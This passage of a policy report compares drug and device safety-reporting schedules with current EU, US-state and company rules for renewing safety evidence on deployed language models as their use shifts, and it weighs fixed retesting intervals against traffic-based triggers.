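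A second Merck trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. In the rofecoxib group, 46 people had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem in 3,059 patient-years (one patient-year is one person observed for one year), compared with 26 people in 3,327 patient-years in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, so rofecoxib nearly doubled the risk. At these rates, if a million people took rofecoxib for a year, about 7,200 more of them would have one of these events than if they had taken a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it.

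The formula used earlier for comparing failure rates explains why this took so long to establish. Detecting a doubling reliably takes about 25 events in the comparison group, and APPROVe's placebo group had 26. At the placebo group's rate, 25 events take about 3,200 patient-years. If the 5,000 people in the early trials took rofecoxib for an average of three months, they contributed only 1,250 patient-years, too few even with a comparison group of the same size. APPROVe's first publication reported that the risk rose only after 18 months of treatment, but a 2006 correction withdrew that claim. The early trials may therefore have missed the risk mainly because they recorded too few events, rather than because the risk took time to appear.

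By the time rofecoxib was withdrawn, the standard US schedule had called for 14 periodic reports on it. Case reports were a poor way to find its heart attack risk. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor had little reason to blame a painkiller, and a collection of case reports has no placebo group. Under the current US rule, periodic reports also leave out individual cases from trials run after approval. The company has to send a 15-day report about such a case only if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the harm, which is what people disputed about rofecoxib after VIGOR.

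The schedule's timing was also a problem. Unless the FDA extended them, quarterly reports ended in May 2002, a month after the label changed. But more reports of the same kind would probably have achieved little, and a placebo-controlled trial designed in 2000 to measure the heart risk would have been much more useful.

The same difficulty applies to some harms from chatbots. People who don't use chatbots also harm themselves, so a developer can't tell from the number of users who self-harm whether its chatbot raised the risk. The developer can count replies that break its rules on self-harm, but it needs a comparison group to measure the effect on users.

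### Medical devices

The EU requires manufacturers to update safety reports more often for riskier medical devices. CiteMedical's *Periodic Safety Update Reports* summarises the rule, Article 86 of the EU's device regulation. Manufacturers must update their reports every year for class III devices, such as heart valves, and class IIb devices, such as ventilators, and at least every two years for class IIa devices, such as hearing aids. For class I devices, which are low-risk products such as bandages, they write a simpler report and update it when necessary. Software that helps doctors make a diagnosis usually falls into class IIa or higher.

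The device regulation requires more detail about use than the medicines rules do. Manufacturers have to estimate the size and other characteristics of the population that uses the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. These estimates could reveal a change in who uses a device even if sales stayed flat. Scilife, which sells compliance software, says that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device reports less frequent, but that the proposal had not yet changed manufacturers' duties.

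Devices that contain AI raise another problem, because manufacturers often want to retrain the AI after the device is approved. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new application to the FDA. In 2022 Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, says how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, provided it tests them as agreed.

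For a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, and require the new version to find at least 90% of the strokes in 500 scans from that brand without losing accuracy on older scanners. The plan sets this threshold before retraining begins, so the manufacturer can't lower it after a disappointing result. Using the program to look for tumours would be outside the plan and would need a new application.

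These plans cover changes that the manufacturer makes, so they don't solve the problem of drift. If a hospital buys a different scanner, the program's accuracy may fall even though the manufacturer has changed nothing. The FDA has started to address this separately. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, which data to rely on, and what should trigger a new evaluation. Neither document sets an interval for retesting.

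There is little evidence on what manufacturers actually do. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined approval documents for 692 devices and found that 9% contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. The true share of devices that manufacturers retest could be higher, because they may run studies that the documents don't mention, or lower, because planned studies may never happen. The 9% figure also doesn't show how often anyone repeats such a study.

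### What a developer could borrow

Most of the schedules for medicines require frequent reports at first and fewer later. That suits a language model whose traffic changes less as the model ages, but a new feature can make the traffic unfamiliar again. Under the American rule, the FDA can bring back quarterly reports after it approves a major change to a drug's application. A developer could likewise return to frequent tests whenever it launches a feature or gives a model access to new tools.

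Risk classes could reduce the cost of testing. The earlier assistant with three categories needs 333,000 clean prompts for a full test, or about 1.3 million a year if the developer repeats it every quarter. If it instead tests questions about medicines every month, coding every quarter and everyday questions once a year, it needs

12 × 3,000 + 4 × 30,000 + 300,000 = 456,000

prompts, about a third as many. The developer would also learn within about a month if questions about medicines had become riskier. The saving makes sense only if failures on everyday questions do less harm, because a rise in their failure rate could go unnoticed for a year.

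A count of harms is hard to interpret without a count of uses. If reports of a side effect double in a year when the number of patients also doubles, the drug is probably no more dangerous. European drug companies have to estimate the number of patients, partly from sales. A language model developer has an exact count of requests, so it can calculate incident rates by category, customer and session length. If it published only the number of incidents, outsiders couldn't tell whether an increase came from more use or a higher failure rate.

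Change plans could also help with shifts in traffic if developers wrote them to cover changes in use as well as changes to the model. For instance, a developer could commit before release to testing a set number of extra prompts about medicines for each percentage point increase in their share of traffic. This would make it harder for the developer to argue, after a popular launch, that the old test was good enough.

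### Where the comparison breaks down

A tablet sold in 2026 normally contains the same drug as one sold in 2016, so safety data can accumulate for decades. Language models are replaced much sooner. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 from ChatGPT after six months, about when its first periodic report would have been due on Europe's current schedule. On the new yearly schedule, no report would have been due before the withdrawal. A useful schedule would have to apply to the product, such as ChatGPT, and include rules for which old results still count after each change of model.

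Drug use also tends to grow more slowly than language model use. Rofecoxib, a bestseller, took more than five years to reach about 20 million Americans, while ChatGPT reached a tenth of the world's adults in less than three years.

Doctors also restrict how people use many medicines. They can check a patient's kidneys before prescribing and stop the treatment if something looks wrong. No doctor holds a general chatbot to a list of approved uses, and someone who signed up for help with a spreadsheet can ask about chest pain a minute later. Traffic can therefore move into an untested category without anyone deciding to allow it.

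In some ways, though, language model developers have an easier task, because most harms from medicines never reach a regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the typical study, 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, 60 reports represent about 1,000 cases. If news coverage raised the reporting rate from 6% to 12%, the number of reports would double without any increase in harm.

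A chatbot's developer can avoid this problem by drawing a random sample from its logs, as long as it keeps them and has permission to use them. American drug companies must keep records of reported harms for ten years, whereas Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Logs also show only part of the harm. If a model recommends a dangerous dose, the developer can find the reply, but perhaps only a hospital will learn that someone took it. Developers therefore need outside reports as well as logs to detect some failures.

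A developer has little reason to wait as long between safety tests as a drug company does if the failures being tested for are visible in the reply itself. Recruiting and observing 30,000 trial patients takes years, while a model that receives a billion requests a day gets 30,000 prompts in less than three seconds. The time between tests therefore depends mainly on how quickly the developer can grade the replies and act on the results.

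## Current renewal rules for AI safety evidence

AI developers also have some duties to renew their safety evidence, but most begin when a company changes its model, not when people change how they use it. The clearest exception is a voluntary European code. The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, address large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. None requires a developer to renew a bound on everyday failures like calculator hacking.

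### The European code

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A company can meet these duties by following the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

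Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code writes a report for the AI Office, which enforces these rules. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include new model capabilities or tools, serious incidents, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other products. They also include evidence that the original test results don't carry over to real conditions, as happens when traffic moves away from the test prompts.

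If the company changes the model on purpose, it must finish the update before it releases the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The update must be based on a full risk assessment, but the company can keep any earlier results that are still appropriate. This seems to allow re-weighting old test results when only the shares of traffic have changed.

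For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. A third exemption covers models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. The first exemption removes the deadline even if traffic has changed, as long as the model hasn't. Older models have no six-month deadline once the company sells more capable ones. GPT-4o, in its third year on OpenAI's API, would be an example.

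For an unchanged model, the code relies on the company to notice that use has changed and to decide whether the change is material. The company must monitor the model after release, partly to find out whether the report needs an update. It must consider suggested methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and log analysis that protects privacy, but it doesn't have to use any particular one.

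A developer could make "material" much less vague by listing a measurable condition in the original report. For example, the developer of the three-category assistant might write that the explanation no longer holds once questions about medicines exceed 4% of traffic. Exceeding 4% would then be a listed ground for an update.

### Monitoring under the AI Act

The AI Act has a separate monitoring duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. This duty applies to the company that provides the hiring software, even if another company developed the model inside it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires a written monitoring plan and gives the Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish a template.

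According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the main rules for high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys. The amendment didn't postpone the monitoring article. But that article depends on the delayed rules, including those that define a high-risk system, so it probably has little practical effect until they apply.

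Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until the provider significantly changes their design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For example, a hiring tool sold to private employers in November 2027 could be screening people for completely different jobs two years later, and that change alone wouldn't bring it under the rules.

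The duties for general-purpose models kept their original schedule. They have applied since August 2025, and on August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers three weeks later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

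### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with the most computing power. Its main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report includes summaries of their risk assessments and lists the model's intended uses, but the section does not require a new report if people turn out to use the model for something else.

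Every three months, the shortest interval in the law, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The law requires them to summarise assessments, so it isn't clear that they have to carry out a new one each quarter.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same yearly review, the same trigger for new or substantially modified models and the same three-month summaries, but the state must agree to any other schedule for the summaries. Large developers must also renew a disclosure statement every two years, but it covers ownership and contact details, not safety tests.

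New York allows 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives California's limit as 15 days. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is imminent danger. These reports could show that a model has become dangerous in a new use, but only after a serious incident has occurred.

Both states also require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that wrote a traffic trigger into its framework would therefore be legally bound by it. It could still remove the trigger if it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

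### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced scheduled Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, they are due every three to six months and cover what the models can do, how they could cause harm and what the company does to prevent it. The company's 2024 policy instead called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of further training. A scheduled report can cover new uses of an old model, at least if they affect one of the catastrophic threats it considers.

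Anthropic can also change the schedule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0, and still includes Risk Reports. Some of the revisions in between were small, such as version 3.1, which Anthropic describes as clarifying the wording in two places. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the move to version 3.0 broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. The same concern gives outsiders reason to be cautious about relying on a voluntary interval.

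The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no regular interval for retesting a deployed model. It covers new frontier models. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as adding a major feature, if they make the earlier safety reports no longer applicable. Adding an image generator could count as such a change, but a gradual rise in medical questions would not, because OpenAI wouldn't have changed the deployment.

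The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model to the public. The company assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

| Rule or policy | When the developer must renew evidence or report | Does a change in use count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions, and after material changes | Yes, if it is material |
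| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Continuous monitoring, in practice from December 2027 | Monitoring may reveal it, but there is no fixed interval for retesting |
| California, SB 53 | For new or substantially modified models; framework review every year; internal-use summaries every three months | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | No |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Every three to six months | The next scheduled report can cover it |
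| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | For new frontier models and significant changes in deployment | Only if OpenAI causes it, for instance with a new feature |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | At first release, and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities | No |

The rules are generally triggered by new models and not by new traffic. Part of the reason may be that they developed from policies built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds these thresholds in nine companies' policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such policies then served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Capability thresholds suit questions such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because the answer depends mostly on the model. They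 are less useful for failure rates, which depend just as much on what people ask.

OpenClaw grew rapidly on OpenRouter in early 2026, and this growth didn't require any developer to change a model. The European code could require an updated report after such a large change in how customers build a model into other software, but the American laws require nothing unless the change leads to a serious incident.

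### Renewals that companies have published

OpenAI has published new safety evidence for models already in service. In March 2025, ten months after releasing GPT-4o, it added a new image generator to the model and issued an addendum to the system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests.

The October 2025 addendum for GPT-5 accompanied the mental-health update, less than three months after the model's release. OpenAI renewed its evidence partly because of how people used ChatGPT, which it had been studying in real conversations with people in distress. Based on this evidence from traffic, the company also said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for later models.

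Even so, OpenAI had changed the product in both cases. No company seems to have published a new safety report for an unchanged model just because its traffic had changed. Some may have written one without publishing it, since reports under the European code go to the AI Office and the full versions don't have to be public.

### Fixed intervals or triggers

The main advantage of a fixed interval is that outsiders can check whether the developer has met it. If a report is due on March 1, anyone entitled to see it knows on March 2 whether it is late. Nobody has to prove that traffic changed, which is important because the developer holds nearly all the data. A schedule also lets the developer book graders and outside reviewers in advance, and it eventually catches slow drift that never looks alarming in any one week.

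The same fixed interval can be too long for one product and shorter than necessary for another. At the doubling times estimated earlier, a worst-case bound would grow in six months by about a third for ChatGPT's topics and at least fourfold for Claude's API traffic.

Triggers are usually faster than fixed schedules and can require far fewer test prompts. Fully retesting the three-category assistant every six months takes 666,000 clean prompts a year. If the only change is that questions about medicines gain one percentage point of traffic each quarter, topping up that category takes 12,000. But triggers rely on the developer to notice the change and admit that it matters, even when the finding could delay a profitable feature.

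Using both gives some protection when a trigger fails. Suppose harmful changes occur at random times, and a trigger catches 80% of them after half a month. With a six-month schedule as well, the other 20% wait three months on average for the next report. The average delay is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1 month,

compared with three months for the schedule alone. With the trigger alone, a fifth of the changes might never come to light. The calculation assumes that the scheduled tests use recent prompts, since repeating the original ones would miss the change again.

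### Keeping a safety case current

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers often write one before a system goes into service and seldom revise it, because revision is slow and expensive. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez et al., 2024) proposes a partly automated way to revise safety cases, borrowed from work on self-driving cars. The developer links claims in the argument to measurable indicators, so that when an indicator changes, it is clear which claims need review.

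For the three-category assistant, the main claim is that fewer than 5 requests in 100,000 end in a failure. This claim depends on how common questions about medicines are and how often the model fails on them. Software can measure how common they are every day, and the developer can estimate the failure rate by grading a small sample each month. If either number exceeds its limit, the developer knows which part of the argument to repair and can leave the evidence on coding as it is. The method can't help with an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as the assumption that no new use would appear after release.

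*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, applies a similar idea to deliberate misuse. A hypothetical developer pays testers to get past its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many people that effort would deter, and so how much risk remains. The developer can rerun the estimate during deployment, for instance when someone publishes an easier way around the safeguards. But the estimate depends on assumptions about how many people would try to misuse the AI model and how easily they would give up. Both are much harder to measure than the testers' effort.

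Companies could include such indicators in the documents they already write. METR (2025) offers a free template for a framework under the European code, with sections on monitoring after release and on updating model reports. A developer could list its indicators and their limits there and send the AI Office the readings every month. The office could then check whether any reading had crossed its limit, which would remove much of the advantage of fixed intervals.
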